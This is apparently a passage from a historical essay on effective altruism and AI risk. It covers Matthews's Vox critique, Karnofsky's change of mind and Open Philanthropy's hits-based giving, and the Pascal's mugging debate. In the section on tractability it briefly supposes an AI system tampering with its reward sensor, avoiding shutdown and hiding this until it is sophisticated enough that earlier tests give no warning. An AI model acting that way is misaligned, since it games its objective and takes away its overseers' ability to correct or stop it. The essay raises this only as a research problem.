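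Matthews's article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), appeared in Vox that August. He wrote that the movement was very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry, and that its priorities increasingly reflected their interests. "The computer science majors have convinced each other," he wrote, that the world's best hope was computer science research. Several people had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" in comparison. Others had said that even a minute chance of saving 10^52 future people was worth more than any reduction in poverty, and Matthews objected that such logic could justify almost anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprinted that passage.

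The article spread quickly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarized it for people who work in charities. Matthews later judged *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, the most persuasive reply.

Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, replied politely in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They said people focused on AI were a minority. A Google executive who directed $100 million a year towards education, development and renewable energy had spoken just before the conference's AI panel. They agreed that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of the poor, and saw some truth in Matthews's complaint that the movement was too self-congratulatory. They said the Centre already had a full-time employee working to make the movement more inclusive.

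Ryan Carey was less conciliatory in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*. He wrote that MIRI had rejected arguments from tiny probabilities years earlier, and that Matthews could have learned this by asking its staff at the conference. But Carey did not dispute that people there had made such arguments to Matthews, so some of MIRI's sympathizers were evidently unaware of its official view.

Carey also thought the charge of self-interest was unfair because critics faulted people worried about AI either way, calling them ignorant if they were not computer scientists and self-promoting if they were. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe, and that Russell had become worried only after a long career in the field.

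Matthews more likely saw people overrating the importance of work they enjoyed and were good at than people pursuing money. This was closer to what he had meant, and Carey's reply did not rule it out. Some of the people he met did later make a lot of money from AI, but hardly anyone could have counted on that in 2015. Chris Olah, who was at Google in 2015, went on to co-found Anthropic. A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* estimates that Anthropic's seven founders have promised about $37.8 billion to charity.

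### Bostrom in *The New Yorker*

That November *The New Yorker* published *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long profile of Bostrom. It described how he drank a vegetable smoothie for lunch, avoided shaking hands, and wore an ankle band engraved with contact information for the company that would freeze his body when he died. Khatchadourian saw a longing for immortality throughout Bostrom's writing. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, said the whole debate was "really about religion" and that people were using the end of the world to cope with being human.

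Bostrom was open about all this and reminded Khatchadourian that his background was in transhumanism. His plans for his own body explain why he hoped for so much from technology, but they don't affect whether a very capable machine would be dangerous. Khatchadourian seems to have understood this, because he explained the argument at length and quoted both its supporters and critics such as Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who thought AI was "eons away".

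The article quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who was then at Google. He told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he also said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI.

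Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, highly recommended the profile on the Future of Life Institute's website. She also quoted, without objection, its summary of Bostrom's view that even the tiniest reduction in the chance of extinction is almost infinitely valuable. Three months earlier, Carey had criticized Matthews for attributing similar reasoning to the field. The groups' own publications differed, so reporters understandably did not know what the groups believed.

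### Press access and choice of words

The clearest change in how the groups treated the press followed the Vox article. Journalists at the 2015 EA Global could quote anything they heard, but Matthews says the organizers changed this rule for every later conference because of him.

The Puerto Rico conference on AI safety in January 2015 was also closed to outsiders, but it took place seven months before the Vox article. Tegmark, who hosted it, told Khatchadourian that the participants did not usually meet and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights. He evidently wanted opponents to listen to one another. Bad press may also have been a reason for closing the conference, but that is a guess.

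Bostrom was also wary of visitors because he thought some knowledge could itself do harm. When Khatchadourian asked to watch a discussion at the Oxford institute, Bostrom hinted that some subjects were this kind of "information hazard". Yudkowsky had banned talk of the basilisk under a policy against spreading such hazards. Bostrom handled the matter better by letting Khatchadourian watch one session, on whether a disaster such as a continent-wide famine could lead to human extinction.

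The Puerto Rico meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", a much milder phrase than talk of human extinction. Bostrom was similarly careful when he spoke to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that year. He began by saying it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full potential, and avoided mentioning existential risk.

The groups wanted AI researchers to sign letters and work on safety, which is a more obvious reason for this change of language than anything journalists wrote. Steinhardt had advised MIRI in January 2014 to start from ordinary software failures for much the same reason. Bostrom worried that interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars would "swallow up" concern about the longer term, though he thought it might also build bridges to other researchers.

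The groups were less careful about the images they used. People who worried about AI had good reason to dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*, because they feared machines that were indifferent to people rather than hateful. Frank explained this correctly in *Harper's*, despite his title. Bostrom disliked science fiction, and Carey wrote that he avoided it so as not to bias his thinking. Yet Khatchadourian saw a poster of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, at Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom had based the institute's logo on the black monolith from the same film.

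### Matthews changes his mind

In 2022, Matthews was still unsure what to make of effective altruism. In a Vox article, *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, he described it as a "multi-billion-dollar complex" that hoped to influence American politics and world history, and admitted he found the movement hard to write about dispassionately.

By 2026 Matthews had changed his mind about AI, writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss the subject. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions were worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. He had also been prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism.

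Matthews was no longer a journalist when he wrote this essay. He joined Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in December 2025, according to its page *Dylan Matthews*. He works there on economic growth, not AI, and he mentioned the organization in the essay, but he was praising a community that his employer had funded for years. His reasons are easy to check, however, and the progress of AI since 2015 supports them. He did not withdraw what he had written about the movement's lack of diversity or its members' dismissive talk about poverty.

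Some readers thought he had conceded too much. In the forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one skeptic saw little evidence that the community had made AI safer and suspected that companies would have done much of the same research anyway, since customers want reliable products. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj asked whether the prediction itself had done harm. Another participant in the forum discussion gave a reason to think it had. People worried about AI had helped DeepMind's founders meet investors and had supported the creation of OpenAI, which may have started the race between AI companies earlier.

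## Open Philanthropy's case for funding speculative research

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI ten years before Matthews did. In 2012 he had told donors not to give to the Singularity Institute, but by 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, which had a great deal of money to spend and had made the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

GiveWell advised many individual donors, who needed strong evidence because they had little time to investigate a charity themselves. GiveWell Labs, which took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, instead advised a few very wealthy people, above all Tuna and Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recounts that it gave up GiveWell's emphasis on proven, cost-effective programs and looked for important causes that other funders had overlooked, even when the case for them was debatable. This left Karnofsky free to reconsider the dangers of AI, which he did mainly because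 he came to think he had misread the silence of AI experts.

### Why the experts were silent

In September 2016, Karnofsky described his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had first heard the argument that AI could be dangerous in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people such as Vassar and Shulman. He found it fascinating and saw no particular reason to assume that a powerful AI would be friendly. But he felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas, so he looked at who else accepted them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise.

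He explained this with a general belief that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that a community of credentialed experts has studied it. The Institute's staff did not seem to be those experts. If the real experts were silent about the Institute, he thought, they probably had strong objections and were not bothering to make them. By 2012 he guessed that their objection was the one about tools, which his friends in technical jobs often found intuitive.

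He also distrusted his liking for the Institute's supporters. He enjoyed their blunt, explicit way of arguing, and suspected that he and they both overrated ideas expressed that way. He tried to become more like people who had accomplished something than like people who argued as he did but had accomplished little.

He began to doubt his explanation in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned from them that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, but had no definite reasons to dismiss the danger. In January 2014 his team started a brief investigation and talked to a few researchers. By June he thought the field was more likely to be neglecting a real possibility than to have good reasons for doing nothing.

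Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and found much the same message as MIRI's, stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a powerful AI objectives that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools. His friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could not have had an unstated answer to them.

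Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. But reports from the conference convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist.

He concluded that no established field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI. The subject mixed technical and social questions, did not bear directly on any problem people already faced, and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

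This explanation has held up well. The 2009 AAAI panel gave no reasons for its reassurance, and most of the experts in one 2025 survey had never heard of instrumental convergence. Karnofsky's evidence was weaker, because much of it came secondhand from friends. The explanation also only removed a reason for doubt, since experts' silence about a danger they have not studied is not evidence that the danger is real. This was enough for Karnofsky, because he had accepted the basic argument since 2007 and the experts' silence was a large part of what had held him back.

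Holden Karnofsky concluded that, on the whole, he should not have changed his mind sooner. New observations had changed his view, and he had found no plain error in his earlier reasoning, though he acknowledged that other people had educated themselves better in the same time. This assessment was probably too generous. In early 2016, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to discuss its plans and had 25 conversations in about two months. A few such conversations in 2012 would have tested his theory before he published the lack of expert support as a point against the Singularity Institute.

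### New rules for strange ideas

Karnofsky hoped to recognize the next cause of this kind faster, so he changed how he judged ideas that could be very important but sound "wacky" and have no expert support. He would be slower to treat that lack of support as evidence that an argument was wrong, and would need less proof to conclude that people were ignoring an idea simply because they had never looked at it. He would also spend more time investigating such ideas and give more weight to arguments that well-informed effective altruists took seriously. He still refused to bet on an idea he had not investigated thoroughly, however logical it sounded.

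He also abandoned his 2012 view that worldly success was a test of good reasoning. After spending more time with conventionally successful people, he decided they were often too busy to think carefully about such topics, or had trained their minds for other work. A successful machine learning researcher might never have had the time or desire to consider where the technology would lead. He now gave more weight to long reflection on a question than to success at something else.

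Karnofsky's trust in effective altruists is harder to defend. He trusted them more partly because they had seen the danger of AI early, and he took the danger more seriously partly because he had come to trust them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) admitted that his changes of mind had helped to cause one another. Beliefs that support each other in this way can all be wrong. He did have some separate evidence, because his staff had compared many possible causes and chosen farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, which effective altruists also favored, though many of those staff were effective altruists themselves.

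### Doing without feedback loops

Karnofsky demanded that the Institute test itself because he believed in feedback loops in general, meaning regular checks against results. He used to think that people who could not try something, adjust it and try again had little hope of doing much good, but he relaxed this view after reading history.

One of Holden Karnofsky's first projects at GiveWell Labs was to look through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy. He was surprised by how impressive they were, and by how many had turned out close to the original plan with little testing. He also learned about Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the American military's research agency, DARPA, all of which had produced a great deal of value despite facing little competition or accountability. He was also struck by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who reasoned from simple premises to conclusions that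 now look far-sighted, including equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the legalization of homosexual acts.

Bentham is a risky example, because people remember him partly for having been right. Many others must have reasoned just as boldly to foolish conclusions that nobody reads any more. Karnofsky knew about this problem, called survivorship bias, and answered that the philanthropic successes came from a handful of very large foundations, so they were not a lucky few out of thousands. He had also looked for famous scientists who were badly wrong outside their own subjects and found fewer than he expected. But he admitted that he kept no good records of this reading, and none of it shows how often untested plans succeed.

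His conclusion was modest enough that these doubts did not undermine it. He wrote that there was "some scope" for speculative work, but that most progress still came from trial and error and that even the effective altruists who impressed him most gave too little weight to feedback. He thought people with little time to investigate could sensibly ignore speculative projects and give to GiveWell's top charities.

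### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had already turned this view into a policy that April, in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support projects that were "more than 90% likely to fail" if success would do enough good. He would value a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 early deaths the same as one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise did nothing, because both would prevent 500 deaths on average. He suspected that philanthropy resembled investing in start-ups, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

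Karnofsky supported his argument with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crops in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent decades building a legal movement in the United States without knowing whether it would succeed, and it changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. A "hit" can therefore do enormous harm, which is a serious possibility for anyone funding work on a technology as powerful as advanced AI.

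He then rejected several rules that are sensible elsewhere but that he thought would have ruled out such successes. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, because gathering it takes money and effort, which means that well-supported ideas usually have other backers already. It would not defer to expert opinion, since a grant might succeed by changing that opinion. He would have worried if no experienced person agreed with him, but he was willing to take a side when experts disagreed. Staff would not have to justify every grant convincingly in writing, because he feared that this requirement would lead them to avoid good grants that were hard to explain.

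Karnofsky relied on knowledgeable people rather than on evidence and consensus. A staff member had to know a cause deeply, including its other funders and the reasons they might have turned a project down. For each project, staff considered how much good it would do if everything went right and how much damage it would do if it was misguided. Karnofsky questioned staff about the project's weak points and expected them to have already thought these through. When they found a strong leader with an unusual approach, he preferred to fund that leader with few or no conditions rather than pay an unremarkable group to carry out a plan that Open Philanthropy liked.

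Holden Karnofsky knew that funding speculative research could look like arrogance and might sometimes be arrogance. He thought people could tell the difference by whether a funder admitted its doubts, studied the case against its own ideas and followed ordinary ethics. Those are good habits, but a funder can have all of them and still choose badly.

### AI and the three tests

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how much good success would do), neglectedness (how little attention a problem was getting from others) and tractability (how likely more money or work was to make a difference). In May 2016, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI did extremely well on the first two and reasonably well on the third.

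Open Philanthropy's case for the importance of AI risk depended on the idea of "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more, an estimate he called moderately robust, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but tyrants or terrorists might misuse it, or a system might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers did not foresee. He thought a global catastrophe caused by such a system was fairly unlikely, but the possible damage was so great that the risk still mattered. He gave less attention to job losses because he expected them to come gradually, leaving time to respond.

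Karnofsky argued that these risks were neglected because few people in the large and growing field of AI research worked on them. Most of the organizations that did were close to effective altruism and employed few people with much experience of mainstream AI research. Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants but had since shifted his focus to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale.

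Holden Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He had objected that early technical work would be obsolete before anyone needed it. This worried him less once he believed that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, since the methods of 2016 could then still be in use. He had also learned of problems that researchers could start on at once. For example, a system that learns by collecting rewards might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports them and then avoid being switched off. It might do this only after becoming quite sophisticated, so earlier tests would give no warning. Even if research on such problems led nowhere, it would train people who might be needed later.

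He spent more of his senior staff's time on AI that year than on any other cause, and time was scarcer at Open Philanthropy than money. He also worried about doing harm. He thought publicity about the danger had already produced exaggerated news stories, and that more of it might bring premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject.

The 25 conversations with researchers encouraged him. His staff had looked for skeptics and found fewer than they expected, and most of the researchers had spent little time on the question. The conversations fit his account of why experts had been silent, but they are weaker evidence that experts agreed with him, because a few prominent people who were probably skeptical declined to talk, and those who did knew they were speaking to a funder.

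Karnofsky's forecast now looks cautious, if anything. Alexander Berger, then his colleague and now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as others at Open Philanthropy believed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people who had expected very capable AI soon had predicted its progress much more accurately than he had. That supports the decision to take the subject seriously in 2016, though it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy knew how to spend the money well.

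### An excuse for every failure

A funder that expects nine projects in ten to fail can always say that the latest failure was one of the nine. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, ten in a row will all fail about 35% of the time, and 30 in a row about 4%. A funder could therefore have bad judgment for many years before anyone could prove it from the results.

Wildeford (2016) raised this problem in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, eight months after Karnofsky's post. He was sympathetic to GiveWell's older approach and offered $1,500 for a study of how often such bets paid off. He recognized that some results would take decades to judge and that nobody might ever learn the value of work on existential risk. Campos and Schiff make a similar point about the whole field, which gets little feedback on its strategies because some of the feared events have not happened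 yet.

In 2016 Karnofsky promised only to review the work on AI after about a year. His successors have tightened the policy. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a revised version of his post, rules out projects when staff are not sure what success would look like. It also calls for a strong track record, and has staff forecast each grant's chance of success and check the forecasts later. This answers Wildeford's objection well when a project has visible results. Staff judgment is sound if the grants they give a 10% chance succeed one time in ten rather than one time in a hundred.

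Forecasts are less useful for AI safety, because staff can check whether a research group hired good people but not whether it made extinction less likely. Coefficient Giving's three main examples of hits are in protein design, housing reform and the treatment of farm animals, and its examples of disappointments include pandemic preparedness and malaria. AI appears in neither group. In his letter, Berger does count AI safety among the organization's biggest wins, saying its early money "jumpstarted" the field. The field has certainly grown, but the grants paid for that growth directly, and growth is only a means to making AI safer.

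### A few people's judgment

Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. He thought large groups compromise on defensible projects and rarely choose extraordinary ones. In 2016 he and Tuna had to approve every grant, but he hoped eventually to leave most decisions to whichever staff member knew the cause best. He said he would rather live in a world where individuals back the ideas that excite them, and the better ideas spread, than in one where everyone has to agree first.

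This argument is reasonable when there are many funders, because one can support what another has wrongly rejected. It is much weaker for AI safety, where Karnofsky had found no other private donor of similar size once Musk turned to OpenAI. A researcher whose ideas did not appeal to Open Philanthropy had few other sources of funding. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety became a "near-monoculture". They attribute this partly to the habits of thought that grew up around MIRI and LessWrong, but a dominant funder that looked for people who shared its values is unlikely to have made the field more varied.

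Outsiders also had less information for judging grants as the sums grew. Open Philanthropy had generally published a detailed account of each grant, but in September 2016 it stopped doing so by default. It reasoned that it could keep most of the benefits of openness by explaining its general thinking and major choices. That may be true for readers who want to learn about philanthropy, but anyone checking a particular decision needs to know how the funder made it.

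### Friends and housemates

Karnofsky was unusually frank about his personal ties. In September 2016 he disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's grants to effective altruist organizations. Beckstead knew many more people in the movement than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had influenced his views, but only slightly. The following March, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in Karnofsky's house. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

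He had defended such ties in *Hits-based giving*. He spent his time with the people whose values and ways of thinking were closest to his own, so they were also the people whose advice he valued most. If a few projects account for most of the good a funder does, he argued, refusing to hear about projects from friends could mean missing the best of them. He accepted that this made bias more likely and listed five precautions:

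- telling the people who approve grants about any relevant relationship;
- looking hard for opposing views;
- having key staff understand the main issues for themselves;
- asking how friendships might be distorting their judgment;
- consulting colleagues who had no such ties.

None of the five required anyone to stay out of a decision about a friend. Karnofsky rejected that rule because he would lose his friends' advice, but a funder can listen to a friend's suggestion and then let someone else decide whether to fund it. The best defense of what Open Philanthropy did is that in a small field it may be hard to find someone who is both well informed and unconnected. Even so, the people making these decisions had wide discretion and little feedback from results, so their independence mattered more than it would have at GiveWell, where a reader could check the evidence for a charity without trusting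 anyone.

Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most of the old disclosures from its website because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still have to report their ties internally. Privacy is a fair concern, but the change removed the information that had let outsiders raise this objection.

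The conflict of interest grew as AI companies grew. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who became president of Anthropic. When he later appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, it told listeners that his marriage gave him a conflict of interest and that Open Philanthropy was the charity's largest funder. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. Berger still voluntarily discloses some ties of this kind. In his 2026 letter, he cited a grant to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, as an example of a small early grant that had succeeded, and added in a footnote that his wife had joined the program's staff in December.

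## Can a small chance of a huge benefit justify a donation?

Some of the Singularity Institute's supporters thought that a very small chance of preventing extinction was reason enough to donate. Karnofsky rejected this argument in 2010 and published a mathematical case against it a year later. In 2016, his example of a good gamble was a project with a much higher chance of success, 10%.

### Eight lives per dollar

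Anna Salamon gave the boldest figure in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". She said that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", according to a transcript that a reader quoted under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). Around that time GiveWell was looking for health charities that could save a life for under $1,000. At eight lives per dollar, work on AI risk would be about 8,000 times as cost-effective as a charity that saved one life per $1,000.

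Salamon had multiplied four guesses: an 80% chance that somebody would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone if nobody took precautions, a 40% chance that people would manage the precautions, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason they managed. The product is a little over 7%, and 7% of the 7 billion people then alive is about 500 million. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who found the sums rather absurd, mistook this chance of the work saving the world for the chance of the world ending.

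At eight lives per dollar, saving 500 million people would cost about $60 million. That now looks far too low, since Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI alone was half that and nobody has yet made advanced AI safe. Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. She later lowered her estimate, though she still thought it high, and said she would no longer call any such calculation robust.

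Peter Wildeford, who later asked how often hits-based giving paid off, commented under the fundraising appeal that he would donate to the Institute if the figure was true. Another reader thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. But it was hard to refute the estimate just by lowering the probabilities in it, so a skeptic needed an objection to the method. If the chance that current work would make the difference were 0.01% instead of 30%, saving a life would still cost only about $375.

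### Beckstead's one in a billion

Karnofsky had already argued about the method with Nick Beckstead in August 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit. He worried that giving to existential risk charities might mean "falling prey to Pascal's Mugging". Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, had argued that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God even if God probably does not exist. In Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky devised in 2007, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. His story is almost certainly false, but he can always name a number large enough that multiplying the harm by its probability favors paying him. Nearly everyone agrees that paying would be a mistake, but it is hard to say why.

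Beckstead replied that a single vote in some swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and that nobody would call such a voter the victim of a mugging. He then imagined an effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, it would cut the risk by one in a billion, saving about seven expected lives among seven billion people. He believed that one person's lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that.

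Seven lives is a poor return on a lifetime of giving, since by GiveWell's standard a donor could save as many for $7,000. Beckstead argued only that such a donation was not foolish on its face, and he allowed that other donations might do more good. To prefer it, a donor would have to count future generations as well or believe that the chance was much higher. Salamon believed the chance was much higher, and by her figures a donor who gave $50,000 over a lifetime would save 400,000 people. Beckstead meant his figure to be cautious, but such a wide gap between two people sympathetic to the cause suggests that nobody knew much.

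Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not bother him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he trusted the numbers. He used "mugging" to mean a case in which he had no idea of the probability except that it seemed very low. Beckstead said that people can be confident of a minimum probability without knowing the exact one. For example, he did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky could not name any minimum for the Institute's chance of success, though he agreed that someone who put it above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

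Beckstead made the stronger argument in this exchange. A small research group is unlikely to find something useful, but people have some experience with research groups and none with magicians who threaten billions. By 2012, Karnofsky's own doubts about the Institute's ideas were of an ordinary kind, which he expressed with figures such as 90%.

### Weighing an estimate by its reliability

Karnofsky gave a more general answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). An action's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He objected to donors ranking charities by rough guesses of expected value as if those guesses were exact.

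One of Karnofsky's examples was restaurant reviews. Most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. Three perfect reviews would then raise a new beer's score only to about 3.97, while a hundred would raise it to about 4.88. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities the same way, starting from what they already believe about how much good a donation does and changing that estimate only as far as the evidence justifies.

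Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. The starting belief, or prior, is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The new estimate has an error with a standard deviation of its own. The square of a standard deviation is the variance, and each number counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

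Suppose a typical donation does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates a particular charity's value at 100 units.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 2 |
| 100 | about 0.01% | about 1.01 |

With an error of 100, the true value could easily be zero or 200, so the donor should almost ignore the estimate. Independent evidence can give the estimate more weight. If ten unrelated studies each put the value at 100 with an error of 10, the adjusted value rises from about 2 to 10.

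Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger. He set the prior mean at zero and made the error as large as the claim, because the mugger offers no evidence. A claim of X units is then worth X ÷ (X² + 1), or slightly less than 1/X. A claim of 10 units is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger weakens his case by claiming more. A donor who instead assumed that the mugger was 99.99% likely to be wrong would value the claim at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X does. Karnofsky concluded that people who cut their estimates by some large-sounding percentage might still not be cautious enough.

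He also had practical reasons. If donors always followed the highest estimate, charities would do best to make grand claims and hide any detail that might lower their estimates. Even careful estimates could be badly wrong. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* recounts how GiveWell's staff found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of figures for foreign aid, a field with far more data than AI safety.

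Karnofsky did not want donors to use the formula to make decisions, because nobody could write down the right prior, so he relied on his intuition to supply one. Jonah S., the critic from LessWrong, objected that charities might differ in value by factors of thousands or more, and that intuition often misses such differences. Amodei sided with Karnofsky. He took asteroid impacts and nuclear war seriously, but he never expected to face a real choice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that relieved poverty. Within ten years he had co-founded Anthropic, so his intuition in 2011 did not predict his later priorities well.

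### How much depends on the prior

Yudkowsky, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, pointed out that the prior and the estimate in its charts could not both be right. The first row of the table above has the same fault. If values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a charity is worth 100 is far below one in 10^2,000. A donor who found good evidence of such a charity should decide that the prior was wrong, rather than settle on 50.5, which neither the prior nor the evidence supports.

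The philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like the mugging, even on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value.

Suppose instead that 9,999 charities in 10,000 are worth 1 unit and the other is worth 100. The mean and the standard deviation are both still about 1. But an estimate of 100 with an error of 10 gives an adjusted value of almost exactly 100, rather than the earlier 2, because such an estimate would be very unlikely for a charity worth 1. With an error of 100, the adjusted value is about 1.02, much as before. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds for very poor estimates under either prior. For moderately good estimates, it depends on whether the donor believes that rare, outstanding charities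 exist.

Statisticians call a prior fat-tailed if extreme values are rare under it but not practically impossible. If benefits 100 times as large are 1,000 times as rare, a claim's expected value falls as the promised benefit grows, though good evidence can still make a big claim worth funding. If they are only ten times as rare, the biggest claims dominate every calculation, and a donor would have to give money to anyone who promised a large enough benefit. Nobody has data that could show which ratio is right for attempts to save humanity.

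Karnofsky replied that most of his argument did not depend on the bell curve. In 2013 he agreed that his adjustment counted against existential risk charities only if they relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument for their impact. This position is sound, but narrower than the one many readers had taken from the post.

### Voters and muggers

Beckstead's comparison with voting shows that a donation isn't suspect just because each donor has a tiny chance of making the difference. Suppose that a research program costing $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each dollar would reduce the risk by only one part in 100 billion on average, but the whole program would save an expected 70 million lives, at about $14 each. Medical research and political campaigns also depend on many contributions, each very unlikely to decide the result. The mugger's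 case is different because his story is almost certainly false, however many people pay him.

Beckstead admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Millions of other people vote, but few were likely to join an effort against existential risk. Another commenter, Ian Turner, had pointed out in the same discussion that a donor might also make things worse. High stakes do not answer this objection, because they multiply the possible harm along with the possible good.

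Ordinary charity also has some chance of affecting the distant future, since healthier and richer people may deal better with future dangers. Karnofsky later suggested that people who argued from tiny chances tended to forget this. If he was right, the advantage of existential risk work is much smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. Still, it would be a surprising coincidence if malaria nets, which donors choose for other reasons, were also among the best ways to prevent extinction.

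### What the Institute's leaders believed

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2012 that the Institute's most prominent people did not accept the argument from tiny chances either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2011 that he had told his colleagues "over and over" to stop using it. He thought anyone who could not argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact should not bother, and that the argument shut down debate by making the actual chance of success seem irrelevant. In 2013 he said he would not take up a long-term project with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world.

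He himself argued that AI would very probably have an enormous effect and that people could do something about it. He thought any sensible plan for the world's charity would spend at least $10 million a year on Friendly AI. Tallinn had likewise put the chance of a fatal AI disaster at 10% or more, and Salamon's 7% was not tiny either.

But even if AI was very likely to matter, the Institute might still be unlikely to help, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for its chance of success. One reader asked what people should do if they thought that chance was small. Yudkowsky suggested looking for something with better odds, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If they found nothing, he said, they should back whoever seemed most competent and gamble on something interesting happening. This last suggestion comes close to the reasoning he had rejected.

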